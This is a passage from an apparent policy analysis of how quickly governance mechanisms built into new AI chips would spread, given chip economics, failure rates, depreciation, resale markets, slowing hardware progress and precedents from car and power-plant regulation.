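A data centre with 1.4 megawatts of power could run either 1,000 H100s or 700 B200s, which draw 2 kilowatts each and together provide as much compute as 1,750 H100s. Replacing the H100s with B200s would therefore add 750 H100-equivalents without raising the electricity bill. In March 2026, an H100 on a one-year contract rented for $2.35 an hour. At that price, an H100-equivalent rented for 70% of the year would bring in about $14,400, so the extra compute would earn $10.8 million a year. The 700 new chips would cost $7 million a year, so replacing the old ones would be profitable.

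In general, replacement pays at a site with fixed power when

R > C / (1 − E<sub>old</sub>/E<sub>new</sub>)

where R is the yearly earnings of one H100-equivalent, C is the yearly purchase cost of one H100-equivalent of new chips, and E is compute per kilowatt. Here C is $4,000 and the old chip has 57% of the new one's efficiency, so R has to exceed $9,300, or a rent of about $1.52 an hour. The threshold is very sensitive to how much chips improve. If the new chip were only 20% more efficient than the old one, R would have to exceed $24,000.

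Whether to replace H100s with B200s also depends on the B200's price. Cao and colleagues put a B200 at $75,000 when bought as part of a complete server. At that price, the break-even rent is $2.85 an hour, and the owner should keep the H100s unless they can be sold for a good sum.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* also treats a power shortage as a cost. It increases the effective price of electricity by the value of the time that GPUs sit idle waiting for it. In two of its cases, that price is around $1.20 per kilowatt-hour, well above the $0.76 at which a B200 becomes cheaper than an H100.

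Power limits should therefore speed up coverage at existing sites, since governed chips would replace legacy ones. But Rajgopal (2026) notes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that new chips can need different buildings, power equipment and cooling. An owner who has to rebuild the hall to install them might leave the old chips in place and build elsewhere.

### Why H100 rents rose in 2026

Rents determine how long the owner of a working chip keeps it running. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour to rent in the summer of 2023, and the spot price, for rentals without a long contract, had fallen to $3.60 by early 2025, according to Zeoli. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year contracts at a low of $1.70 in October 2025. One-year contracts then rose almost 40% by March 2026, and the spot price stood at $2.75 in mid-September. Most observers had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell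 chips, which offer cheaper compute, became available.

Zeoli's spot prices for renting an H100 were higher in 2026 than in late 2025 but far lower than in 2023, so they don't support CNAS's statement in May that an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. Some customers did renew contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before.

The main cause was that demand grew faster than supply. Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens people wanted from AI models was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. It calls the demand figure highly uncertain because the totals mix small models with large ones. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the new demand to image and video generation and to AI agents, which do long tasks in many steps.

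New chips couldn't make up for the shortage. Memory prices rose four- to fivefold in a year, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. As a result, some operators postponed or abandoned new installations, which left more customers competing for the chips already running. AI laboratories also renewed their H100 contracts, some until 2028, so those chips did not return to the market. H100s were still the best value for some training work.

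A shortage like this slows the spread of a governance mechanism because manufacturers can't make enough governed chips and owners keep legacy chips they would otherwise have replaced. CNAS reports that Meta decided to run some older data centres for longer because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough.

The A100 shows how long this can continue. Amazon's cloud service rented it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli puts its running cost at about $0.40 an hour. If rents keep falling at the same rate, they will reach the running cost in another five to seven years, when the A100 will be 11 to 13 years old. CoreWeave, a cloud company, signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029.

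### How often chips fail

Few chips fail so badly that they need replacing. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Zeoli reports that technicians replaced six of these GPUs, which works out to 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements. Average utilisation was about 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, so these chips may have had less wear than those in a commercial cluster.

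Memory errors are more common than replacements, but they rarely make a chip unusable. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that on each of three supercomputers, with 10,693 Ampere GPUs between them, fewer than 0.53% of the GPUs had an error the hardware couldn't correct. On the Delta supercomputer, these errors occurred 3.2 times as often per chip on H100s as on A100s. The H100's recovery functions, which can swap a faulty row of memory for a spare one, dealt with 92% of them.

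People often quote a failure rate of 9% a year for the H100. The figure comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which faulty GPUs and memory interrupted 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions, and that most memory errors need only a restart.

The main evidence for a high failure rate comes from an older supercomputer, Titan, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. Its GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Titan as the basis for assuming that 30% of compute wears out each year. But Titan looks like an exception. Even the replacement GPUs installed in it in 2017 lasted longer. Oak Ridge later ran 27,756 V100s for five and a half years, and only 0.4% had an uncorrectable memory error.

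The assumed failure rate has a large effect in the slow case described earlier, where compute grows by a factor of 1.2 a year. Coverage then takes 12.6 years to reach 90% if no chips are retired, 12.1 years if chips fail at the H100 rate, and 4.3 years if they fail at Titan's rate. Planning on Titan's rate instead of the newer H100's would make a mandate look almost three times as fast.

Old chips don't seem to fail much more often than new ones, although the evidence is thin. In a year of running 128 used V100s, Cao and colleagues lost one GPU, five CPUs and two network cards. They had stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and removed the weak ones, so the result applies to screened chips.

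### The age at which working chips leave service

Cloud companies have typically withdrawn Nvidia's data-centre chips after seven to nine years. According to Zeoli, Google and Microsoft dropped the K80 after about seven years, Microsoft dropped the V100 in September 2025 after eight, and Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026 after nine. None of these chips had stopped working. Losing software support can also lead owners to retire a chip. In August 2025 Nvidia released a version of CUDA, its programming platform, that no longer supports the V100. Owners can stay on the older version, but new AI software will gradually stop running on it.

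*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that GPUs in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, are used intensively for five to six years and then for lighter work for several more. Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully utilised, though the company has an interest in telling investors that its chips last.

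Cao and colleagues give a much shorter figure of about three years from shipment to decommissioning, in line with warranties. Some first owners may have kept chips for only that long when new ones were easy to get. But three years doesn't fit the cloud companies' withdrawal dates or the contracts that keep H100s from 2023 in use until 2028.

If owners retire chips at a certain age, a constant yearly retirement rate is the wrong model for the legacy stock. When compute grows 2.6 times a year, about 85% of it is less than two years old. Most legacy compute would therefore be young when the first governed chip ships, and little of it would reach retirement age for years. The table compares a constant 10% yearly rate with a rule that retires every chip at age eight.

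| Years after the first governed chip ships | Legacy compute left at 10% retirement a year | Legacy compute left if chips retire at eight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 94% |
| 7 | 48% | 62% |
| 8 | 43% | 0% |

Under the eight-year rule, about 14 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 would still be running five years later, and the legacy stock would shrink much faster after that. At a constant annual retirement rate of 10%, 8.9 million would still be running after five years. Real owners wouldn't all retire their chips at the same age, and chips that they sell could last well beyond eight years. But a low retirement rate in the first few years of a mandate wouldn't mean that the legacy stock was permanent.

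### The dispute over depreciation

Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected useful life, and each year's share is called depreciation. A longer expected life lowers each year's depreciation and raises reported profits. According to theCUBE Research, Amazon raised its estimate from three years in 2019 to six in 2024, and Alphabet and Microsoft raised theirs from four years to six in 2023.

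In January 2025 Amazon and Meta changed the useful lives they assign to servers, in opposite directions. Amazon cut the useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five. Its reason, quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, was "the increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. Amazon's annual report for 2025 (copy on edgar.tools) gives a range of five to six years. Amazon had also decided to retire some equipment early, which added $920 million to its depreciation in late 2024, according to Deep Quarry. Meta, which had used four to five years, extended the useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. Hudson Labs reports that this reduced Meta's depreciation by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

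The investor Michael Burry argues that the large technology companies depreciate their chips over too many years. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal thinks that the continued use of old chips doesn't prove the accounting right, because a chip can keep working after it has lost most of its value.

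Burry could be right about profits even if owners switch off no chips early. An owner has already spent the purchase price, and would lose even more by switching off a chip that still earns more than its running cost. Fortune (2026) reports an argument by Brightman, another critic, that a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, operating costs and cost of capital. That is a sensible test of whether the chip was a good investment, but it doesn't show when the owner would benefit from switching it off.

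*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) avoids this confusion by defining depreciation as the rate at which an asset's rental value falls as it ages. By that measure, the A100 has lost about 18% of its value each year, and cloud companies are still renting it out. The useful lives that companies assign to chips in their accounts are therefore poor evidence of when legacy chips will leave service. Even if an AI company went bankrupt because its chips earned too little, its creditors would probably sell the chips to someone who could run them at a profit.

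### Where used chips go

A resold chip isn't retired, though its first owner may report it that way. Resale prices vary widely. Cao and colleagues found V100s, which cost $10,000 at launch, selling for about $60 each in bulk in March 2026. The smaller version of the A100 had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900, while an H100 still sold for $18,500.

A high resale price can make replacement worthwhile for an owner with plenty of power. An owner who keeps an H100 gives up $18,500 from selling it, or about $4,600 a year over four years, and pays $980 a year for electricity. The total, about $5,600 a year, is more than the $4,560 a year that the same compute costs from a B200 bought at $40,000, but less than it costs from one bought at $75,000. However, a buyer pays $18,500 for the H100 only because it is still worth running, so the sale doesn't reduce the world's legacy compute.

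The new owner may be much harder to supervise. Cao and colleagues assembled a cluster of 128 V100 GPUs in 2024 for about $32,000, roughly the price of one new H100, and by March 2026 a copy would have cost $22,000. Completing a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in three months would take about 30,000 V100s, which at that price would cost around $5 million with their servers. This assumes that the chips achieve a third of their peak speed and that buying so many wouldn't raise the price.

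Such a cluster would be hard to hide because it would draw about 18 megawatts, and awkward to use because V100s have little memory and slow connections by current standards. Cao and colleagues used theirs to run models, not to train them. Second-hand H100s could match the cluster's 16-bit performance with about 5 megawatts, but the GPUs alone would cost around $70 million. The oldest legacy chips are therefore cheap but conspicuous, and newer ones are more practical for someone who wants to avoid attention and can afford them.

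Electricity prices also affect where used chips end up. Old chips use more electricity than new ones for the same work, and Cao and colleagues found them economical mainly where power is cheap. Used chips may therefore move from a few large American companies to owners in countries whose governments haven't adopted the mandate.

The effect depends on how much the largest owners sell. In the earlier example, the five big American companies still hold 6.3 million H100-equivalents of legacy compute after five years, and scattered owners hold 2.1 million. If the five companies sold a tenth of theirs to small buyers, the scattered owners' total would grow by 30%. Google would probably contribute little, because few outsiders have the systems to run its TPUs. Nvidia's GPUs work in standard servers and are easy to resell.

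A rule that applies only when a manufacturer sells a chip would miss all these later sales. Regulators could record serial numbers at the first sale and require owners to report each transfer, but they would have to start while large companies still own the chips. In Vincent (2026), *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Linda Li of the firm Re-Teck makes a similar point about business planning, saying that before operators install AI hardware, they should decide what will happen to it after its first use. Waiting would make a government buy-back cheaper per chip, since prices fall with age, but by then many of the chips could belong to people the government can't find.

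## How slower hardware progress weakens governance built into new chips

A governance mechanism built into new chips spreads only as fast as people buy those chips. When each generation is far better than the last, developers have a strong reason to buy it even if it carries a control they dislike. But if new chips are only slightly better, owners lose little by keeping the ones they have.

Petrie and Aarne come closest to making this argument in print. They say that slower growth in deployed compute would delay the displacement of older chips, and they think it unclear whether that growth can continue past 2030, because AI would start to need a significant fraction of all electricity. But they are discussing the total amount of compute rather than how much each chip improves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, makes another part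 of the argument, that developers would find it much easier to comply with a rule that added 1% to their training costs than one that added 20%.

If chips improve more slowly, buyers gain less from new hardware, so they buy less of it and keep their legacy chips for longer. A developer who avoids the governance mechanism by staying with legacy chips also falls behind more slowly. And buyers will tolerate less expense or inconvenience from the mechanism, because a governed chip offers less extra performance to make up for it.

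Some of these steps are much stronger than others, and slower progress also helps governance in ways the argument leaves out.

### Purchases can grow while chips stagnate

Buyers may keep spending more even if chips hardly improve. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending on 24 kinds of AI chip, in 2025 dollars.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Price-performance compared with the year before |
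|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | +23% |
| 2025 | $196 billion | +91% |

Spending tripled in 2024, when price-performance rose modestly, but grew only 1.6-fold in 2025, when price-performance nearly doubled. Better chips presumably didn't cause the slower growth in spending. After ChatGPT's release, companies wanted far more compute than they had, and they bought whatever Nvidia could supply. The figures show that demand for AI can outweigh the effect of price-performance during a boom, but they are weak evidence about a quieter market.

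Slower improvement would still reduce how much compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth at 2.5 times a year for the compute sold each quarter and 1.49 times for price-performance, so spending must be growing about 1.7 times a year. The next table starts from that pace and changes one or both rates on the day the first governed chip ships. It assumes that every new chip has the mechanism and that nobody retires any chips.

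| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in price-performance | Time to 50% coverage | Time to 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.49 times | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.7 times | 1.1 times | 10 months | 3.2 years |
| 1.7 times | None | 10 months | 3.5 years |
| None | 1.49 times | 11 months | 4.0 years |
| None | 1.1 times | 12 months | 6.9 years |
| None | None | 13 months | 9.8 years |

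If chips stop improving but budgets keep growing, reaching 90% coverage takes one more year. If budgets stop growing as well, it takes seven more. Chip progress and budget growth could easily stop together, because investors pay for data centres partly in the expectation that compute will get cheaper, and some would stop if it didn't. But a company that needs a certain amount of compute would have to spend more to get it if chips stopped improving. Nobody has seen how AI companies behave when chips stagnate outside a boom, so the bottom rows of the table are a real possibility.

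Half coverage takes about a year in every row, because buyers now add nearly as much compute each year as already exists. This lends some support to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that hardware governance doesn't need universal coverage and should concentrate on new compute entering the market, since the ungoverned share will fall as governed chips spread. The argument is good if half coverage is enough, but weak for aims that need 90% or more, because those depend on growth continuing for years.

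The reply also depends on when the slowdown starts. If the stock has been growing only 1.2 times a year for a long time before the first governed chip ships, new sales are small compared with the existing stock. If no old chips are retired, governed chips then take 3.8 years to reach even half of the stock.

### Old chips stay in service longer

Slower progress gives owners less reason to replace working chips. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an owner's site has no spare electricity and that new compute costs $4,000 a year per H100-equivalent and is rented out 70% of the time. Replacing five-year-old chips pays once compute rents for about $0.80 an hour if energy efficiency has improved 1.4-fold a year, but the rent has to reach $1.72 if efficiency has improved only 1.1-fold a year.

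Cloud companies have withdrawn Nvidia's chips after seven to nine years, during a period of fast improvement. If chips improve 1.3-fold a year, a new chip is about eight times as good as an eight-year-old one. At 1.1-fold a year, that gap would take 22 years to open, so owners who waited for it before replacing a chip would keep the chip almost three times as long.

One objection to this argument is that chips wear out and need replacing, however slowly new ones improve. At the Delta supercomputer's H100 failure rate of 0.82% a year, only about a sixth of chips would fail in 22 years. The rate may rise as chips age, and most probably wouldn't last 22 years in practice, but no data-centre AI chip is old enough to test this.

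Chips are more likely to be retired because they lose software support than because they wear out. Nvidia has already dropped the V100 from its latest programming tools. If new generations differed less from old ones, Nvidia could support old chips more cheaply. But it would also have a stronger commercial reason to end support, since customers would have few other reasons to upgrade. So slower progress doesn't necessarily mean that owners would keep chips for decades, but a regulator can't count on wear to take old chips out of use.

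### Falling behind more slowly

The disadvantage of keeping old chips compounds. If chips improve by a factor of g each year, matching one new chip after n years takes g<sup>n</sup> old ones.

| Yearly improvement | Old chips needed after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.2-fold | 1.7 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 1.3-fold | 2.2 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 1.4-fold | 2.7 | 5.4 | 29 |
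| 1.5-fold | 3.4 | 7.6 | 58 |

Suppose somebody wants to match a governed cluster of 100,000 new chips using five-year-old ones. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, they need 540,000 old chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts with cooling and other overheads, as an H100 does, the site needs about 750 megawatts, which is very hard to hide. If chips improve only 1.1-fold a year, they need 160,000 old chips and 225 megawatts. The larger site would also cost more than three times as much to power.

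Developers stop using chips for frontier training well before the chips wear out. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. If developers abandon a chip once newer chips outperform it by a certain factor, and improvement slows from 1.3-fold to 1.1-fold a year, the median would rise to about 11 years. A legacy chip sold just before a mandate could then stay useful for frontier work for a decade.

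These effects concern keeping up with other developers and don't apply to a limit on absolute capability. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three months takes about 19,000 H100-equivalents regardless of what new chips can do, so slower progress doesn't increase the legacy stock's ability to train such a model.

Slower progress can even help with that kind of limit. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governing compute works better when dangerous capabilities take a lot of it and each unit is expensive. As hardware improves, each unit gets cheaper. At $40,000 for a B200, the chips for that training run cost about $300 million. After five years, equivalent new chips would cost $41 million if hardware improved 1.49-fold a year, and $190 million if it improved 1.1-fold a year.

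The price of new chips limits what anyone will pay for old ones. V100s fell from $10,000 each to about $60 largely because newer chips do so much more. With slower progress, legacy chips would keep more of their value, and a small group that wanted ungoverned compute would have to pay more for it. A government or large company that already owned legacy chips could use them for longer without buying anything. The weaker incentive to upgrade is therefore more worrying for agreements between states than for keeping compute away from small groups.

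Slower hardware progress also makes inspections easier if it slows the growth of total compute. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates how many chips inspectors would have to sample to catch a forbidden training run from snapshots recorded during training. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, it estimates that catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations within 30 days, with 90% probability, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year and about 232 inspectors. The number of inspections rises in proportion to total compute, so five years of growth at 2.5 times a year would raise the number of inspectors to nearly 23,000, while growth at 1.2 times a year would raise it to about 580.

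### The burden buyers will accept

A mechanism can burden a chip's owner in many ways. It might use extra power, slow the links between chips, make repairs harder or shut down a machine after a false alarm. Let G be the price-performance of a governed chip, before any burden, relative to the best ungoverned chip the buyer can get. Let b be the fraction of the governed chip's value that the mechanism takes away. The buyer prefers the governed chip as long as G × (1 − b) is greater than 1. The largest acceptable burden is therefore

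b = 1 − 1/G

A buyer offered a chip with twice the price-performance will accept losing up to half of its value. If the improvement is 49%, the buyer will accept losing up to a third, and if it is 10%, about 9%.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if there is high-level support. The table shows how much chip progress would cancel out each increase.

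| Increase in cost | Progress needed at 49% a year | Progress needed at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 weeks | 2.5 months |
| 5% | 6 weeks | 6 months |
| 20% | 5.5 months | 23 months |

At the current pace of hardware progress, a manufacturer could add a fairly expensive governance mechanism and still offer better value than last year's chip. If progress slowed to 10% a year, a 20% cost increase would cancel nearly two years of progress, and a competitor could win customers by continuing to sell an old design. A mechanism for a slower market therefore has to be cheaper to run, which may mean accepting weaker security. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* similarly notes that the history of arms control suggests the strictest verification measures may make compliance with treaties less likely.

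The burden is often uncertain or different for each buyer, but the formula treats it as known and uniform. Nvidia once used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its gaming GPUs, which made the chips less valuable to miners but did not affect people who only played games. Similarly, a location check would barely affect an honest data centre, while a smuggler could be left with chips that don't work. No improvement in performance compensates for that, so faster progress makes governed chips more attractive to lawful buyers but not to the people the mechanism is meant to stop.

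A mandate on every seller would remove the choice between governed and ungoverned new chips. CNAS argues that this is feasible because the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips is in a small number of allied countries. If they all required the mechanism, a buyer who wanted new compute would have to accept it or turn to a supplier outside the group. A mandate on Nvidia alone would be much weaker because buyers could switch to other sellers. Google and Broadcom, for example, have recently begun selling Google's TPUs to outside customers. By Epoch AI's measure, Google's v6e TPU provides 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, though that figure uses what Google pays to have the chips made, and outside customers would pay more.

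Even if all new chips had to include the mechanism, buyers could still get legacy chips without it on the used market. Buyers who dislike the mechanism would bid up the price of legacy chips until they were no longer a better deal than governed ones. Because the supply of legacy chips is fixed, this wouldn't greatly reduce sales of governed chips. It would mostly shift legacy chips to the buyers who object most strongly to the mechanism, some of whom would have innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.

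Huawei is the main supplier that a mandate on allied countries would not cover. Suppose its price-performance trails Nvidia's by three years. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, a buyer free to choose either would accept losing about 70% of an Nvidia chip's value to governance before switching to Huawei. If it improves 1.1-fold a year, the buyer would accept losing only 25%. Slower progress at the frontier therefore weakens allied governments' leverage over foreign buyers, even if Huawei stays three years behind.

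Governments can partly offset this by giving governed chips an advantage that doesn't depend on speed. CNAS proposes "advance export market commitments", under which the US Commerce Department would promise manufacturers future access to export markets if they built in specified security features. A customer whose only legal alternative is a much weaker chip has a reason to accept those features even when the best chips have stopped improving.

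### When one design sells for longer

If chips improved more slowly, Nvidia would presumably launch new architectures less often, which would help governance in one respect. A governed design that sold for four years instead of two would cover twice as many years of output, and auditors would have to check new designs half as often.

The last ungoverned design would also sell for longer. If a requirement came just too late for one architecture, the next would arrive in four years instead of two, and every chip sold in the meantime would add to the stock of ungoverned chips. A law could prevent this by banning the sale of ungoverned chips after a set date. Manufacturers would then have to revise or withdraw a design that was still selling well, and would probably lobby hard for a later date.

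Longer cycles also delay repairs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* points out that security features often need several versions before engineers get them right. If a mechanism needs three versions, the third arrives four years after the first on Nvidia's present two-year cycle, and eight years after on a four-year cycle. Firmware updates could fix some flaws sooner, but not those in the circuits.

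### Whether chips are improving more slowly

Price-performance has recently risen faster than usual. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Since the early 2010s, it has grown 32% a year, doubling roughly every 2.5 years.

The recent average combines a slow period with a fast one. Price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while Nvidia was selling mostly Hopper chips, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Anyone looking at the figures in mid-2024 might have concluded that progress had almost stopped. Three years of data with one large change of chip generation aren't enough to establish a new trend.

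At least one earlier prediction of a slowdown in chip progress has not come true so far. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argued that progress had slowed from the V100 to the A100 and again to the H100. It estimated that performance per dollar rose about 27% a year between the A100 and the H100, and that fifteen more years at that pace would bring a 38-fold improvement. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for the period since 2023, the same improvement would take about nine years, though the two estimates measure performance differently.

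Energy efficiency has improved more steadily. According to Tech Policy Press' *Putting speed limits on silicon chips*, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years on average between 1946 and 2009 (56% growth a year), and every 2.29 years after that (35% a year). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds almost the same recent rate, 34% a year, for leading AI machines, nearly all of it from more efficient chips. Epoch AI gives two figures for individual chips that don't quite agree, a gain of about 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, or 29% a year. These recent rates are all slower than the twentieth-century pace but well above 10%.

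Chipmakers have nearly exhausted one way to speed up AI chips, which is to use numbers with fewer bits. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and the common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room for them to shrink further. The 49% trend won't directly show the loss of these gains, because it multiplies speed by the number of bits, so a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long counts as no improvement. Buyers will notice the loss, however, because they care about how much work the chip does.

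The GB300, the rack version of the B300, offers 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200 on Epoch AI's figures, and it made up about half of spending in the last quarter of 2025. The gain comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic. The two chips have the same 8-bit speed, so a developer who needs 8-bit arithmetic would get little of that gain.

The memory shortage could also slow improvements in price-performance, since high-bandwidth memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. But suppliers can end a shortage by building more factories, which wouldn't remove a physical limit.

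Peak speed also misses some of the recent improvement, which is why Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If the starting stock counts as one unit of each and no chips left service, new chips added 3.6 units of agent capacity and 1.6 units of peak compute. Per unit of peak compute, they therefore had about 2.25 times the agent capacity of the older chips. A company that sells AI agents has a much stronger reason to upgrade than peak speed suggests. If peak speed stalled, better memory and links between chips could preserve that reason for a while, though they may do less for someone training a model.

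Physical limits are the main reason to expect a lasting slowdown. Manufacturers already make features approaching the scale of individual atoms. Dennard scaling, the tendency of smaller transistors to use proportionally less power, had largely ended by the early 2010s. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* quotes a 2022 statement that Moore's law, loosely the growth of chip performance, had slowed from a tenfold gain every five years to a doubling, which would be about 15% a year. AI chips have improved faster by using more specialised designs and numbers with fewer bits, but designers can't repeat those gains indefinitely.

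No other technology looks ready to take over from silicon. Sastry and colleagues think quantum computers are a long way off and poorly suited to training AI, and that optical computing is mostly speculative. They consider brain-inspired "neuromorphic" chips useful mainly for running trained models. They say it is unclear how long present trends will last or where the limits are. A slowdown in hardware progress to 10% or 15% a year is therefore plausible within the working life of a mechanism designed today, but current data don't show one.

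### Deliberate slowdowns

Some people want governments to deliberately slow chip progress. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that states could delay whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, by regulating chip factories worldwide. Emulation needs far more computing power and therefore ever more advanced factories, which are expensive, few and easy for states to act against. *Little attention seems to be on discouraging hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests slowing or halting the development of more advanced chip factories. In discussing speed limits, Tech Policy Press notes that a few large companies do the manufacturing, so outsiders can see fairly easily how the industry works.

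A cap on the performance of new chips would preserve the value of legacy chips. Without improvement, a legacy chip would still match a new one after five or ten years, so buyers would have no performance reason to accept any burden from a governance mechanism. If the cap were below the best existing chips, buyers would have a performance reason to prefer legacy chips. A cap at H100 level, for example, would make every legacy B200 worth more than a new governed chip.

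*Slowing Moore's Law* and the LessWrong post avoid this problem by assuming existing hardware is too weak to be dangerous. The essay's argument only works if brain emulation needs more computing power than the world already has. The post contends that about 50 million GPUs a year, at current specifications, are unlikely to pose an existential risk "regardless of the level of software progress". If that is right, it doesn't matter who keeps the old chips. But developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so the assumption becomes harder to defend the longer the cap lasts.

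*The Closing Window* (2026) takes existing chips more seriously, warning that smuggling and legal sales could spread so many that governments could no longer rule out large numbers of untracked chips. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and nobody knows how much spread would be too much. On this view, limiting new chips is not enough unless governments also know where the old ones are. The draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would restrict chip research, also depends more on tracking and supervising existing chips the longer its restrictions last.

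The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on its timing. Suppose the first governed chips are three years away. If the stock of compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year until then, the legacy stock will be 16 times its present size when they arrive. If governments hold growth to a factor of 1.2 a year, it will be only 1.7 times its present size, about a ninth as large. Coverage would then rise more slowly, but for a limit on absolute capability, having far less ungoverned compute would easily outweigh that delay.

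A slowdown that begins just as governed chips arrive does much less good than one that begins later. Suppose total compute grows 2.5 times a year until governments stop all chip production. If they stopped it a year after the first governed chip shipped, coverage would stay at 60% until old chips failed or owners retired them. If they waited three years, it would stay at 94%. The legacy stock would be the same size in both cases, but its owners would be competing with 15 times as much governed compute after three years, compared with 1.5 times as much after one.

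A cap that applied only to ungoverned chips could also help a governance mechanism spread. Manufacturers could still sell faster chips if they included the mechanism, so buyers would still upgrade for better performance and legacy chips would keep falling behind. This would suit a government mainly concerned about unmonitored use, but it would not meet the goals of proposals to slow hardware, because total compute would keep growing.

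## What happened when rules applied only to new equipment

Governments have often applied safety and pollution rules to new machines and exempted those already in use. Economists call this vintage-differentiated regulation. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews the American evidence. Legislators like such rules partly because building a control into a new plant is usually cheaper than adding it to an old one, and partly because it seems unfair to change the rules after people have bought something. Existing owners can also organise against a rule, as California's drivers did in the 1960s when they fought off a requirement to retrofit their cars, whereas future buyers don't yet know the rule will affect them. Established companies may even welcome strict standards for new plants, because the standards make it harder for competitors to enter.

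The same reasons would favour exempting legacy AI chips. The exemption would also give companies that already own a lot of compute an advantage over newcomers, who would have to buy governed chips.

### Old cars stay on the road

In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht argued that strict emission standards for new cars could increase pollution for several years. The standards make new cars more expensive, so some buyers choose used cars instead, which raises used-car prices. An owner scraps a broken car when the repair would cost more than it adds to the car's value. If a car is worth $1,000 in working order and $200 as scrap, a repair is worthwhile up to $800. If used-car prices rise by 10%, the limit becomes $900, and some owners repair cars they would otherwise have scrapped. Economists now call this the Gruenspecht effect.

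Gruenspecht tested the argument on the 1981 US standards for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. He estimated from past data how strongly car sales and scrapping respond to prices, and combined this with a separate estimate of how much the standards added to the cost of a car. His results are therefore calculated, not measured directly. Stavins reports that, compared with a baseline of no new standards, new-car sales were 2–5% lower over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher, while nitrogen oxides fell from the start. Six years after the standards took effect, emissions of all three pollutants were below the baseline, and by 1990 carbon monoxide was 4.5% below it and hydrocarbons 15% below.

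Gruenspecht also considered paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars, and found that this would have reduced emissions more than the standards did.

A costly mechanism in AI chips would likewise reduce sales of new chips and keep old ones in use longer. But an effect of the size Gruenspecht found would hardly reduce coverage while compute grows quickly. If total compute would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.6 in a year, and the mechanism cut sales of new chips by 5%, coverage after one year would be 60% instead of 62%. Few owners retire chips in the first years of use, so the mechanism would delay few retirements.

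The increase in pollution has no close parallel in AI chips. It happened because new cars were already cleaner than old ones before the new standard, so delaying their purchase added pollution. New AI chips would have no governance mechanism without a mandate. A mandate that kept legacy chips in service longer would be less effective than expected, but it wouldn't leave more compute ungoverned than having no mandate.

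### Exemptions for old power plants

Since the 1970s, the US Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme has set strict standards for new power plants but exempted existing plants unless their owners substantially modify them. The law's supporters expected companies to replace old plants with cleaner ones. Several economists have tested whether the exemption instead kept old plants running.

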